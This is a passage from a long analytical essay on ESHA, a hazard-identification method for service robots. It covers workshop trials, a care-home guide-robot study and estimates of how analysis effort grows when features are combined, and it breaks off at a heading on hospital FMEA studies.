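| Safeguards | Add a protective stop, a bumper underneath, a sensor pointing at the floor, sensors that scan the terrain, and a compass sensor to detect a fall. |
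| Instructions | Train users to notice that the robot can't climb stairs. |

The entry about a wall presumably means that the robot should treat stairs as something it can't pass. If it does, nothing bad happens. The rest of the row is based on the case in which it doesn't.

The three kinds of safety measure come from the practice behind international robot standards. Inherent measures are built-in properties or passive constraints that prevent an encounter from doing harm, such as soft materials or a weak motor. Safeguards are active functions, such as a controller that limits the robot's speed. Instructions warn users about dangers when designers can provide neither of the other two. Dogramadzi and colleagues valued this match with the standards because it helps designers turn a survey into a coherent safety specification.

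The row shows how ESHA is supposed to work, and it would give a designer several useful ideas, such as a sensor pointing at the floor that could find the edge while the robot still has time to stop. But the entries are uneven. A caution sign is closer to an instruction than to an inherent measure. A compass shows which way the robot is facing. A tilt sensor would be better at detecting a fall, but too late to prevent it. Teaching residents that the robot can't climb stairs offers little protection to someone with poor eyesight who has asked the robot to lead the way.

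The row also leaves out an obvious danger. The resident is walking with a hand on the robot, and if it goes over the edge they may lose their balance and fall too. The student recorded that the robot might hit the user, but not that it might lead the user down the stairs. The guideword brought up the staircase, but the analyst still had to work out what could happen there.

### The 2011 workshop

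The first people to try ESHA, apart from its developers, were researchers in INTRO, a European project that trained young roboticists and was developing two demonstration robots, the waiter and a robot for urban search and rescue. At a workshop in Bristol in September 2011, ESHA's developers gave a tutorial on the method and held a practice session on each robot.

Four people spent less than two hours analysing the robot waiter. In one row, they considered water, other liquids or broken glass on the floor. The earlier SHARD sessions had listed a drink on the floor as a consequence of a weak grip or a jammed door, but this group listed it as a cause, because the robot could slip on it and fall over. They proposed that the robot travel slowly and use sensors to detect and avoid irregularities in the floor. In another row, they considered a doorstep, which could tip the robot onto people, and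 suggested a floor sensor and a venue without small steps.

Dogramadzi and colleagues judged the session effective. The group covered several hazardous scenarios and produced numerous safety requirements, and would clearly have found more with more time. But the group needed the authors' help to complete the survey. Participants struggled with the column for failure details and left it out, and they had to be told that "interaction details" meant normal operation.

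The search-and-rescue robot was meant to search a damaged building for victims alongside a human rescuer, and to clear light rubble off anyone trapped. The participants had no previous training in hazard analysis. They assumed that the building had collapsed and had a fire inside, that old floor plans would be useless, and that the robot had wheels and could lift about 7 kilograms.

Going through the guidewords, they noted broken stairs, mud and gravel, the sharp contrast between daylight outside and darkness inside, exposed electrical cables, and cracks in the floor. They then worked out a row for the edge of a vertical drop. Driving over the edge can wreck the robot and injure people below. They suggested sensors mounted high on the robot, several kinds of scanning, and a long body with its weight in the middle, so that the robot wouldn't topple even if its front passed over the edge. They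 also suggested an explosive bolt to secure the robot before it fell. The bolt would need its own hazard analysis, since people may be trapped in the building.

Their published lists stop at surface obstacles, with no entries for volumetric obstacles or agents, so they include the cracks in the floor but not the victims, the firefighters or a search dog. People do appear in the worksheet, for instance as the ones a falling robot might land on. But a team that takes the guidewords in order and runs out of time will leave out agents before anything else, and encounters with agents are the most likely to hurt someone. A team with only an afternoon might do better to start with agents and work backwards through the list.

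The authors wrote that one workshop session became "a little chaotic" because the guidelines didn't make clear that participants should finish one row before starting the next. They thought this made it easier to overlook parts of the analysis, and planned to make the procedure more prescriptive.

They also had to give up part of their original idea, which was to keep the survey independent of the robot's mission so that the mission wouldn't bias the analysts. The participants needed a general idea of the robot's job, though not its details, to say where it would go and what it might find there. For example, a robot that serves drinks on a terrace will meet wasps and gusts of wind that a robot in a hotel bar won't.

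### The care-home study

The care-home study of 2012 was a master's dissertation by a co-author of the ESHA paper. The student first broke the guide robot's job into tasks, then listed the features and filled in worksheets for some of them. In 2014, Dogramadzi and colleagues described the study as the most extensive application of the method so far.

The list was still limited. The student compiled it by brainstorming and never surveyed an actual care home. Fellow students and supervisors joined several sessions, but the team included no care experts. Dogramadzi and colleagues wrote that the list was good enough for a dissertation but not for a commercial product, which would need an on-site survey. They also noted that a domain expert might challenge some assumptions in the worksheets.

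The list is still varied. It includes saloon doors, moving decorations and spilt marbles, and it describes people by qualities relevant to the robot, such as attention, hearing, walking speed, and whether they are sitting, standing or lying down. It also includes children who deliberately misuse the robot by playing with it. But it omits the hoists that staff use to lift residents and oxygen tubes trailing across bedroom floors, both of which a care worker might have added.

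### Why the analysts' knowledge matters

Dogramadzi and colleagues' main lesson from the care-home study was that ESHA, like more established forms of hazard analysis, needs a team who know the setting well. The guide robot was manageable to analyse because it works in something like a home, and most people know what homes contain. The rescue robot was much harder because none of the researchers or their supervisors knew enough about search and rescue to be confident about which hazards they had found or missed.

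The guidewords can't make up for a lack of experience with the robot's surroundings. "Ambient conditions" will remind anyone to think about light and temperature, but only someone who has worked in collapsed buildings will know which gases collect in the basement or how often the rubble shifts after the first day.

Advice from carers on a robot that helps people stand up shows what such knowledge adds. *Understanding Gaps in Standards, Regulations and Training Needs for Healthcare Professionals* (Caleb-Solly, 2022) lists the hazards that came out of consulting them. A user might let go suddenly because the phone rings. Someone with arthritis might want to stop but be unable to release the handles. Someone with wet hands might lose their grip, and someone with a bent back might hit their head on the robot. A person might also fall into the gap between the bed and the wardrobe, where it is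 difficult to get up even with help.

An ESHA team could in principle identify both the phone and the gap beside the wardrobe by treating the phone as a point source of noise and the wardrobe as an immovable volume. But the danger lies in the gap, which isn't an object, and in how the ringing affects a person who is halfway out of a chair. Engineers working through the categories would have to imagine events that carers have seen happen.

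The SAM demonstrator project's *Identifying hazards*, healthcare guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, makes the same point about hazard identification in general. It treats the search as partly a social process. Success depends on the analyst's experience, the time available and how well the team involves people who know the work, as well as on the choice of guidewords. The guidance also warns that studying only the technology and its main task gives quite a different picture from studying the whole clinical setting. This supports the case for a survey like ESHA, which the guidance doesn't mention.

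### How strong the evidence from the trials is

The trials show that people with little or no training can use the guidewords to identify relevant encounters, and that they think of things they might otherwise have missed. The second finding rests on the participants' own impressions. The authors reasoned that if the categories were unhelpful, analysts would complain that they were hard to apply or got in the way of clear thinking. That is a lenient test, especially when the method's inventors have just given the participants a tutorial. Complaints also can't reveal hazards that nobody thought of.

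A stronger test would give similar teams the same robot and the same amount of time, have one use ESHA and another SHARD or plain brainstorming, and compare their lists with a record of what the robot later encountered. None of the trials did this. SHARD and ESHA were both applied to the robot waiter, but by different people, over six sessions in one case and less than two hours in the other.

The paper describes the work as preliminary. It covered many applications at a shallow level, to see early on whether the guidewords made sense, and it acknowledges that the guidewords might be biased towards wheeled robots in towns and homes. The planned next step was a complete ESHA of a single application, which would properly test the claim that the method can find all the reasonably foreseeable hazards of a given environment.

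### Checklists as an alternative

Some of the same researchers had tried a simpler solution two years earlier. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) pointed out that engineers had well-established ways of finding hazards in hardware, software, interfaces and functions, but that robotics engineers had paid little attention to hazards from people and the environment. They suggested this was partly because engineers feel they already understand how their system works and so underestimate how its surroundings can affect it. People make this worse by constantly changing those surroundings, such as by closing doors, adjusting the lighting or leaving a toolbox in the way.

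Woodman and colleagues therefore combined SHARD with their own checklist to remind analysts of risks from users and surroundings. They used the results to build a safety system that monitors the robot while it works. In experiments with a simulated robot, they injected faults into its sensors and controllers, and the safety system consistently detected and handled them. These experiments tested how well the robot copes with dangers its designers already know about. They provide little evidence about whether the checklist had identified the right dangers, and according to Dogramadzi and colleagues, the 2012 work concluded that nobody could show the checklist to be complete.

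A checklist of specific items and a set of categories fail in different ways. A checklist that omits guide dogs won't lead an analyst to them, whereas the category "animals" probably will. But a checklist that names wet floors will remind even a tired analyst of them every time, while the same analyst might read "surface obstacles", think of rugs and move on. ESHA's checklist lists examples under each category. This seems the best arrangement, as long as analysts don't mistake the examples for the whole category.

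A checklist can also grow with experience. If a robot slides on a spilt milkshake, its manufacturer can add milkshakes to the list, and the next team will consider them. ESHA's categories wouldn't change, because a milkshake on the floor already counts as a surface obstacle, so the incident wouldn't inform later analyses unless someone added milkshakes to the examples.

### Use since 2014

By early 2021, seven years after the method appeared, its developers had not published a full ESHA of a product. Harper and Caleb-Solly wrote that their applications had so far been "restricted to small or partial application problems". They had tried the method in further workshops, including one with the SOCRATES project and one at the European Robotics Forum in 2020. Participants generally liked it, but the reports were anecdotal. Most participants were robotics researchers and students, and safety engineers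 who have to sign off a real product might be more critical.

At the time, Harper and Caleb-Solly were applying a revised version in two fields. One was assistive robots for health and social care, where users are often vulnerable and their needs change over time. The other was driverless road vehicles, where they were reviewing a vehicle's route feature by feature and turning the results into test scenarios for a simulator. ESHA suits this use because each row describes an encounter and a way it could go wrong, which is most of what a tester needs to stage it. Harper and Caleb-Solly planned to publish the classification for each field as they completed it, and eventually an ESHA handbook.

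Most of what has appeared since is advice to use the method. In a September 2022 talk, Caleb-Solly assigned HAZOP, SHARD and similar techniques to the internal and mission-related hazards of physically assistive robots, STPA to the effects of complex system architectures, and ESHA to the surroundings. Caleb-Solly also listed cats among the complications of testing robots around vulnerable people, and these would come under "animals" in an ESHA.

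Harper's talk, two months later, concerned construction robots, which had no safety standard of their own. He recommended that builders carry out an ESHA "or equivalent, not older methods". This goes further than the 2014 proposal, in which the survey preceded a conventional analysis rather than replacing it. The earlier position is safer because protecting a bricklayer who stands next to a robot takes both analyses. ESHA could alert a team to the bricklayer's presence, but it has no guideword that would lead them to consider a gripper that lets go too early.

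Harper also rearranged the guidewords. In the original scheme, only obstacles and simple objects had a shape, and agents were a separate group. In the 2022 version, shape and motion are separate properties of any object, so a child both has volume and moves with a purpose. This is tidier, and it helps analysts remember that a robot may at first sense a person as something much simpler. Someone lying on the floor with an arm stretched out might register as a low, thin line. Harper's examples of ambient conditions also include noise, air quality and electromagnetic interference, which are all common on building sites.

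Other researchers have cited ESHA without adopting it. Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues (2023), in *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task*, mention both ESHA and the Woodman checklist in their review of earlier work. They use STPA and a mathematical model of how often collisions would occur to analyse two wheeled robots that carry dangerous chemicals around a laboratory where people are working. They conclude that the main problems lie in control, communication, power and the retrieval of sensor data. These problems are all inside the robots or between them, as would be expected from an analysis that starts from controllers and commands.

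Dogramadzi and Caleb-Solly, who helped develop ESHA, haven't always relied on it. They co-wrote the 2021 study by Delgado Bellamy and colleagues, which applied SHARD and STPA to the dressing robot. That choice is understandable, since the robot mainly endangers the person it is dressing. Stefanakos and colleagues also used SHARD and STPA as the basis for their 2026 analysis of the mammography robot, which works in a room where few things should turn up unexpectedly. ESHA has more to offer in cafés, shops and care homes, but its use there is still poorly documented.

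No published ESHA appears to cover a whole commercial robot yet. Manufacturers seldom publish their hazard analyses, so some may have used the method privately. The amount of work involved is another likely reason. Harper and Caleb-Solly noted that complexity and the number of possible combinations might limit how practical ESHA is, and the student in the care-home study completed worksheets for only some of the features on an unfinished list.

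## How the number of interactions grows with tasks and environments

The care-home robot had one job in one kind of building, but a commercial robot may have several jobs in many kinds of places. Dogramadzi and colleagues predicted that the number of non-mission interactions would then "grow rapidly", until listing them by hand cost too much and designers could no longer credibly say they had taken every reasonable step to find hazards.

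The paper gives no derivation for this prediction, no formula for the number of interactions, and no estimate of the hours involved. But the ESHA worksheet is regular enough that a reader can work out how its length depends on the robot's tasks and surroundings. The length depends most on how many features the analysts consider at once, which the prediction leaves out.

### One feature at a time

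Suppose a robot has T tasks, its environment contains F features, and the analysts apply G failure words, such as "too little interaction", to each encounter. If each row covers one feature, during one task, with one failure word, then the worksheet for that environment has

rows = T × F × G

For several environments, the analysts work out this product for each one and add the results.

The number of tasks belongs in the formula because the same feature can be harmless during one task and dangerous during another. A child who runs up to the care-home robot while it waits for a call may get a bruise. If the child runs up while the robot is leading a resident down the corridor, the robot may brake, and the resident, who has a hand on top of it, may fall. Civil aviation analysts make a similar distinction in functional hazard assessment, a method that Dogramadzi and colleagues review. They consider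 three failures of each function (it doesn't operate, it operates when it shouldn't, or it malfunctions) and judge the consequences separately for phases of flight such as take-off, cruise and landing.

Doubling either the tasks or the features doubles the rows. Growth is linear in each factor, but the factors multiply, so a manufacturer that gives its robot five times as many tasks and sells it into five times as many environments has 25 times as many rows to fill in. That is rapid enough to justify the prediction's wording, but a manager can still predict the extra work and budget for it.

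### Features that occur together

Some hazards arise only when two features are present together. The analysts may decide in the row for wet floors that the robot should slow down, and in the row for toddlers that it should stop. Neither row covers a robot that brakes for a toddler on a wet floor and slides into the child. To find that hazard methodically, the analysts need a row that combines wet floors and toddlers.

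The number of ways to choose k features from a list of F is the binomial coefficient

C(F, k) = F! / (k! × (F − k)!)

where F! means F × (F − 1) × … × 1. For pairs this comes to F(F − 1)/2, and for triples to F(F − 1)(F − 2)/6. The worksheet for one environment then has T × C(F, k) × G rows.

For a fixed k, this is a polynomial of degree k in F. If the number of features doubles, the number of pairs roughly quadruples and the number of triples rises about eightfold. The numbers of tasks and environments still only multiply the total, so these two quantities, which Dogramadzi and colleagues named, matter less than the number of features in each combination.

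### All subsets and sequences

Growth becomes exponential only when analysts try to cover every possible scene or every possible history. If each of F features may be present or absent, there are 2^F possible scenes, and every new feature doubles the number. With 90 features, there are about 10^27 scenes. No team would try to analyze them all or need to, because a collision rarely depends on every feature of the scene.

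The number of possible sequences of encounters grows exponentially with their length. A robot that has L encounters in a row, each with any one of F features, has F^L possible histories. With 90 features, there are 8,100 histories of two encounters and about 66 million of four. The order can affect safety. A robot that drives through a puddle and then brakes for a child does so with wet wheels, which would still be dry if it had met the child first.

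Harper and Caleb-Solly addressed this problem more directly than the 2014 paper did. They described a "combinatorial expansion" in the situations that analysts must consider when the environment has no fixed limits. In their example, an analyst could list every kind of road piece, such as junctions, straight sections and bends, but never finish listing the roads that someone could build from them. With only those three kinds, a route ten pieces long has 59,049 possible layouts. Harper and Caleb-Solly concluded that a catalogue of combinations might be impossible to complete in practice, even with a complete list of single pieces.

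### A worked example

The illustrative figures below are for the care-home guide robot, because the student's published list gives a realistic number of features. The list has 74 entries, or 107 if compound entries such as "pets" count as several, so 90 is a reasonable round number. The robot has four main tasks, from waiting for a call to finishing the journey. The analysts use the three failure words from the rescue-robot workshop and spend five minutes on each row.

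Each feature then needs 4 × 3 = 12 rows, which take the team one hour. The example assumes a pair or triple of features also takes an hour. The last column is for a more capable robot that performs 20 tasks in five environments, each with 90 features.

| What the team considers | Combinations per environment | Team-hours, 4 tasks in 1 environment | Team-hours, 20 tasks in 5 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
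| Single features | 90 | 90 | 2,250 |
| Pairs | 4,005 | 4,005 | 100,125 |
| Triples | 117,480 | 117,480 | 2,937,000 |

If the team has four members who each cost $75 an hour, the team costs $300 an hour. Analyzing single features would then cost $27,000 for the simple guide robot, which a manufacturer could easily justify, and $675,000 for the ambitious robot. The larger sum would be a heavy expense for a small company, but a large one could spread it over thousands of robots.

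Analyzing the pairs would cost $1.2 million for the simple robot and $30 million for the ambitious one. A team working 1,600 hours a year would need two and a half years for the simple robot's pairs and about 63 years for the ambitious robot's. Analyzing triples would take the same team 73 years even for the simple robot.

Analysing the five environments may take less than five times as long as analysing one, because hospitals, hotels and care homes all have doors, lifts and wet floors. If the team has already analysed half the features of each added environment, it has 270 distinct features to analyse instead of 450, and analysing them singly takes 1,350 hours instead of 2,250.

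This saving shrinks when features combine. If half the features in a new environment are familiar, only about a quarter of its pairs consist of two familiar features. Even if the team has already analysed all of those pairs, the total falls only from 100,125 hours to about 80,000. For example, a team that has analysed wet floors and lifts separately may never have considered a lift with a wet floor.

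### Which assumptions matter

Data from HAZOP-UML suggest that five minutes a row is a reasonable guess. Each of Guiochet's three studies took less than half a person-month (about 80 working hours). Dividing 80 hours by the number of deviations each analyst considered in the use cases and sequence diagrams gives at most two to five minutes per deviation. Those analysts mostly worked alone, and a team that discusses every row would probably be slower.

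The exact time per row has little effect on the point at which the work becomes impractical. Cutting it from five minutes to two reduces every figure in the table by 60%, but moving from single features to pairs multiplies the work by about 45, and moving from pairs to triples multiplies it by a further 29.

The level of detail affects the analysis time more than the rate does. The guide robot has four main tasks, which the student divided into 16 steps at the lowest level, such as announcing the journey and scanning the planned path. Analysing every step instead of every main task would raise the time for single features from 90 hours to 360. The student's row for the staircase doesn't mention a task. A team that followed this pattern throughout would need only 22.5 hours, but it might miss dangers that arise in only one task.

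The example may also underestimate the work for combinations of features, because it applies one failure word to the whole encounter. A robot could react too little to the wet floor and too much to the toddler. If the analysts applied the three words to each feature separately, every pair of features would have nine cases instead of three, and the hours for pairs would triple.

#### Skipping implausible combinations

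Many combinations don't need a full hour, so the assumption that they all do is the one most open to challenge. A bookcase and a loudspeaker are no more dangerous together than apart, and the robot can't be in a bedroom and a kitchen at once. An experienced team would dismiss such pairs at a glance.

Guiochet's results suggest roughly how much time this could save. For his two factory robots, the analysts found 4% of the message deviations worth interpreting in SAPHARI and 42% in PHRIENDS. Suppose the care-home team takes ten seconds to dismiss an implausible pair and an hour to analyse a plausible one. The 4,005 pairs would then take about 170 hours at the SAPHARI rate or 1,700 hours at the PHRIENDS rate, both far below the 4,005 hours needed to spend an hour on every pair. A manufacturer might well pay for 170 hours of analysis.

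Triples are still hard to cover, because they would take about 5,000 hours even at the SAPHARI rate. For combinations of four features, the ten-second glances alone would take 7,100 hours. Quick dismissal therefore lets a team consider combinations with roughly one more feature.

These estimates apply a rate taken from messages in a diagram to features in a building, where plausible combinations may be more or less common. They also assume that analysts can recognise a dangerous pair in ten seconds. Glare from low sunlight on polished tiles could hide the top of a staircase from the robot's camera, but a tired analyst on the three-thousandth pair could easily miss this because the two features seem harmless.

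#### Rows and hazards

The number of distinct hazards grows much more slowly than the number of rows. The SAPHARI analyst considered 2,520 deviations, including deviations of the use-case conditions, and found 28 hazards, or one for every 90 deviations. A team that stops early may therefore have found most of the hazards.

However, the worksheet does not show this. If the MIRAS analyst had stopped halfway, they would almost certainly have recorded the fall, which came up 98 times, but would have had about an even chance of missing the obstruction of medical staff, which came up once. The extra rows are worth filling in mainly for rare findings like this.

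### Why HAZOP-UML did not explode

Guiochet writes that "no combinatory explosion happened" in any of his three studies. His robots also moved among people in busy places, but this result need not contradict the worked example, because the two counts measure different things.

In HAZOP-UML, the number of deviations to consider grows linearly with the number of elements in the diagrams. The SAPHARI diagrams contained 122 messages, and the analyst considered 18 deviations for each, or 2,196 in total. An ESHA that takes one feature at a time also grows linearly. In both methods, each row changes one thing and leaves everything else as the designers intended.

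Keeping the diagrams simple also helped. Guiochet warns that HAZOP leads to a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations or too much detail.

The number of rows stays the same however many features the building contains, because features such as a child, a dog and a wet floor all share the single "as well as" row for a condition.

The count would grow if the diagrams included conditions such as lighting. An analyst who worked through the SAPHARI messages once for bright light and once for dim light would have 4,392 deviations. Adding wet and dry floors would double this to 8,784, and adding crowded and empty rooms would double it again. Ten such yes-or-no conditions would produce more than two million deviations. The finding that the number of deviations does not explode is correct for the interactions in the diagrams, but it is no reason to expect the same of interactions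 that nobody has drawn.

### Robots without a fixed task list

All of these formulas need a value for T. The robot waiter and the guide robot have one because their designers listed each robot's tasks. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such list. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional hazard analysis depends on a finite set of functions fixed in advance, while open-ended instructions give a robot an "effectively infinite functional space".

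A service robot's tasks are effectively infinite because its designers can't list in advance everything customers will ask of it, even though a robot with two arms and a limited battery can't do infinitely many things. One customer may ask the robot to clear the table, and another may ask it to hold the ladder while they change a light bulb. The ladder request brings new features, such as a person standing above the robot, and makes old ones more dangerous.

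Google DeepMind's robotics team has been working towards this kind of generality for some time. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes how the team asked a two-armed robot to perform tasks it hadn't done before, with objects it hadn't seen. In November 2026 the company released a more capable model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as a vision-language-action model, meaning that it turns camera images and instructions in words into movements.

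DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real-world tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). With T set to 200 in the worked example, analysing single features would take 4,500 team-hours for one environment, and analysing pairs would take about 200,000. DeepMind chose which tasks to test, and a customer could ask for a different one on the first day of use.

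The same report describes a humanoid robot using the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, and it succeeded 96% of the time. Here T is one, because the factory decided what the robot would do. An analyst could list the hazards of that job in the usual way, even though the model inside the robot can do much more. (The success rate measures whether the brackets ended up in the right place. It provides no evidence about safety, and the company didn't disclose the number of attempts.)

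#### Tasks added after the design is finished

A robot can also acquire new tasks one at a time. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the creator of a set of robot challenges explains that a person performs a task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot can then do the task by itself. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots did both using vision alone.

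Teaching a robot new tasks by demonstration is easier for a hazard analyst to deal with than open-ended instructions, because somebody has to choose each task and spend time demonstrating it. The manufacturer could require an update to the analysis before training begins. In the worked example, each new task would add 22.5 team-hours per environment for single features, and about 1,000 hours for pairs.

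The manufacturer has less control over what a robot is used for when someone else's software controls the robot. Anthropic found that language models can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to handle the movements. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, argues that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot, much as they can already use any digital tool. If so, a café owner could connect a simple robot waiter to an agent and have the robot water the plants or carry a hot pan to the kitchen. These tasks would fall outside the designers' hazard analysis, which would have covered only serving drinks.

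#### Listing skills instead of tasks

Analysts could list a robot's skills instead of its tasks. However many instructions the robot accepts, it carries them out using a limited set of skills, such as driving, grasping, lifting and pouring. Using the number of skills as T would make the worksheet finite again.

Analyzing skills one at a time works for dangers that arise within a single skill, such as driving too fast, but is less helpful when the danger comes from a combination. Grasping a bottle of bleach and pouring liquid into a bucket may each be safe, but pouring bleach into a bucket that contains an acidic cleaner releases toxic chlorine gas. A robot with 20 skills has 3.2 million possible five-step sequences, even before analysts consider what it is holding or who is nearby. Listing skills therefore replaces an open-ended list of tasks with a finite set of sequences, but that set is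 too large to examine by hand.

Manufacturers don't yet have to solve this for every home. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described such robots as still far from ready for domestic use, despite impressive demonstrations. Many service robots can still have a fixed job, and their designers can look up T.

### Where the limit lies

For a robot with a few tasks in one kind of building, a team can list single features by hand in a few weeks, and can also examine pairs if it is willing to dismiss most of them quickly. Almost no manufacturer can cover all triples. With 20 tasks in five environments, single features take more than a year, and pairs take about 4,000 hours even at the most favourable rate of dismissal. Large combinations are a problem for automated methods too. Chen and colleagues used a language model to combine risk factors,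 but limited their experiments to three factors at a time to keep the work tractable.

This supports the 2014 prediction, with one correction. Analysing a simple robot in a predictable place is manageable, as ESHA's developers believed, but only when each hazard comes from a single feature. When hazards come from combinations of features, the analysis of even a simple robot in a single care home can need more rows than its manufacturer has the resources to complete.

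Dogramadzi and colleagues point out that nobody can formally guarantee that a list of hazards is complete, because a robot's environment and working life have no fixed bounds. This is true of a worksheet of any size. Even after 90 hours of work, the team can't prove that it hasn't missed a feature. Designers can still say that they have found the reasonably foreseeable hazards without this proof, because a competent engineer couldn't be expected to have it.

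Cost can prevent a team from finding every foreseeable hazard, even when the list of interactions is finite. A team with enough money could work through all 117,480 triples. A competent engineer could foresee some of them, such as a toddler, a wet floor and low sunlight that dazzles the robot's camera. If the team runs out of money before reaching that triple, it misses a foreseeable hazard.

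## Why a complete-looking guideword list can still miss hazards

A team with plenty of money can also miss a foreseeable hazard. It may work through every guideword, write something under each, and stop because nothing seems to be left. Dogramadzi and colleagues warned in 2014 that the HAZOP and SHARD lists look so complete that manufacturers might wrongly believe they had found every hazard, which could endanger the public and expose the manufacturers to legal claims. The warning applies at least as much to ESHA, because its developers designed its guidewords to cover everything a robot could meet.

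### Complete categories and complete instances

A guideword list has complete categories if every feature the robot may encounter falls under at least one guideword. A worksheet has complete instances if it lists every hazardous interaction that can happen. For example, a guide dog falls under "animals", but if the analysts write only "cats" under that guideword, the worksheet will miss hazardous interactions with guide dogs even though the categories are still complete.

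Dogramadzi and colleagues distinguished the logical types of hazard, which analysis methods try to cover in full, from the specific instances, which engineers have to supply from knowledge and intuition. They argued that ESHA's categories are complete because everything around the robot is either background or an object, and an object either has a purpose or doesn't. An object without a purpose must look to the robot like a point, a line, a surface or a volume, because a shape has zero, one, two or three dimensions. The guideword "other" covers whatever is left of the background.

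They concluded that the guidewords help analysts find all reasonably foreseeable hazards, "because the logical structure of the classification is complete". But completeness alone doesn't ensure this. A scheme with only two guidewords, "chair" and "not a chair", is as complete as ESHA, because everything in the café falls under exactly one of them. The guideword "not a chair" still wouldn't help an analyst think of a guide dog.

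Adding "other" to the end of any list makes it exhaustive, as in "cups, umbrellas, other". ESHA is more useful than that list because some of its guidewords bring examples to mind, though some do so far better than others. "Animals" works well, but "volumetric obstacles" covers bookcases, waste bins and almost every other solid thing in a building, so it does little to suggest specific hazards. Logic is enough to prove that a list has no gaps, but finding out how many hazards people think of when they use it requires trials with analysts.

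### Features that are hard to classify

ESHA's categories may also be incomplete. ESHA sorts objects by the shape they present to the robot's sensors, and a clean glass door may present none, because a camera or a laser scanner can see straight through it. If the categories cover only what the robot senses, they leave out the door, and the robot may drive into it. If they cover the real shapes of things, the door counts as a surface, but then the analysts are relying on their own knowledge of the building and can no longer argue that the list is complete because it covers everything the sensors can detect.

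In practice, analysts can get round this problem by using their own knowledge when they apply the guidewords. The student who studied the care-home robot knew about glass, and so listed full-height windows and mirrors as terrain features, even though a robot might sense a window as empty space and a mirror as another room.

The group that analysed the search-and-rescue robot listed "smoke and fire" as an ambient condition and then listed fire again as a point obstacle. This overlap falls short of Dogramadzi and colleagues' aim of mutually exclusive categories wherever possible, but it adds only a few minutes of work. A more serious problem is that smoke is dangerous partly because of what it hides, and an analyst can fill in a careful row for smoke without considering a victim lying behind it.

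ESHA sorts individual things into categories, but many hazards are relations between things. The combination of a wet floor and a crowded room, for example, has no guideword of its own. Even a complete list of everything in the café would not include all of these relations.

The robot can also create hazards that weren't there when the analysts surveyed the building. A robot waiter may drip water along its route, attract children who follow it, or stop in front of a fire exit. The water and the children have obvious places in the scheme once somebody thinks of them. The blocked exit is harder to find because the exit is an ordinary terrain feature, the robot is standing still and touching nobody, and the danger appears only if there is a fire. An analyst could find it by asking how the robot should behave near an exit, but most people looking at a door would think about collisions.

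### The attempt to prove the categories complete

By 2021, ESHA's developers had accepted that they couldn't support their original claim. Harper and Caleb-Solly wrote that the guidewords were "never formally derived from first principles" and so couldn't rigorously be called complete. They considered this a serious weakness, because they had developed ESHA to give designers objective evidence of having considered every category of feature.

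They proposed to rebuild the guidewords on a formal ontology, which is a scheme of the kinds of things that exist, with logical rules for how those kinds relate. Theirs would have three layers:

- **Foundational.** The most basic kinds, such as objects, events and boundaries.
- **Domain.** The general concepts of one field, such as system safety or geography.
- **Application.** The kinds of things that matter for one sort of machine, such as assistive robots or driverless vehicles.

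They wanted a foundational layer that was complete, so that nothing fell outside it, and disjoint, so that nothing belonged to two kinds. Disjoint kinds keep the analysis manageable because analysts don't have to consider mixtures of them. The layer also had to describe how parts make up wholes, what causes what, and how situations and events unfold. These requirements would help with some of the hard cases above. For example, a wet floor in a crowd fits into a scheme that includes situations but not into a scheme of shapes.

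Harper and Caleb-Solly hoped to adopt an existing ontology, but none of those they reviewed met all their requirements. Sowa's knowledge representation ontology contained kinds that were both physical and abstract, and so inherited contradictory definitions. Basic Formal Ontology was consistent, but it covered only particulars, such as a specific staircase, and they also needed universals, such as staircases in general. They chose the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), which had the most useful features.

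UFO divides individual things into those that persist through time, such as a chair, and those that happen over time, such as a spill. Harper and Caleb-Solly judged that some things fit neither group and some fit both. They planned to replace this division with the philosopher Zemach's scheme, which divides particular things into four kinds by how they are bounded in space and time.

They also planned to add "fiat" boundaries, which exist because people agree on them. Their examples are the centre line of a road and a doorway between two rooms. These boundaries matter for safety because people behave differently on either side of them. A café has many of them, including the end of the queue and the space behind the bar where staff don't expect to meet anyone. A robot that drives through a queue may cause a collision even if it gives each person plenty of room. An analyst using the 2014 guidewords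 would identify the people in the queue but not the queue itself, which has no shape for the sensors to detect.

#### Where the gaps return

Harper and Caleb-Solly expected to complete the foundational layer, although they called this an informal judgement and weren't sure all their additions would fit together. They expected incompleteness to "creep in" at the domain layer, where the abstract kinds have to describe real places and it may be impossible to list every combination of those kinds.

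Designers most need help with the lower layers, which include the guide dog, the milkshake and the glass door, but the developers doubted they could finish those layers. A proof that everything is either persistent or temporary would be sound, but it would help an analyst in a café about as little as a proof that everything is either a chair or not a chair.

They replied that even an incomplete ontology would show analysts where its gaps were, turning "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns" that designers could take into account when setting safety requirements. For example, a team might know that its catalogue covers single pieces of road but not every junction someone could build from them, and could then test unusual junctions more heavily.

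The reply is right about gaps in the scheme, but it doesn't help with gaps in the analysts' memory. If a team considers liquids on the floor but forgets milkshakes, the ontology will still mark that category as covered, and nobody will know that anything is missing. Harper's 2022 rearrangement of the guidewords has the same limitation, because analysts still have to think of specific cases such as the milkshake themselves.

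### What happens when two teams analyse the same system

The simplest experiment to test whether people think of the right instances is to give two teams the same system and compare their lists. If a method leads competent people to all the important hazards, the lists should be much the same. ESHA's developers haven't published such a test, and the best evidence comes from hospitals.

Most of the hospital studies used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team maps a process, asks how each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. FMEA relies on this map much as SHARD relies on a robot's task model, but it has no standard list of guidewords.

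#### Two hospital teams using the same method

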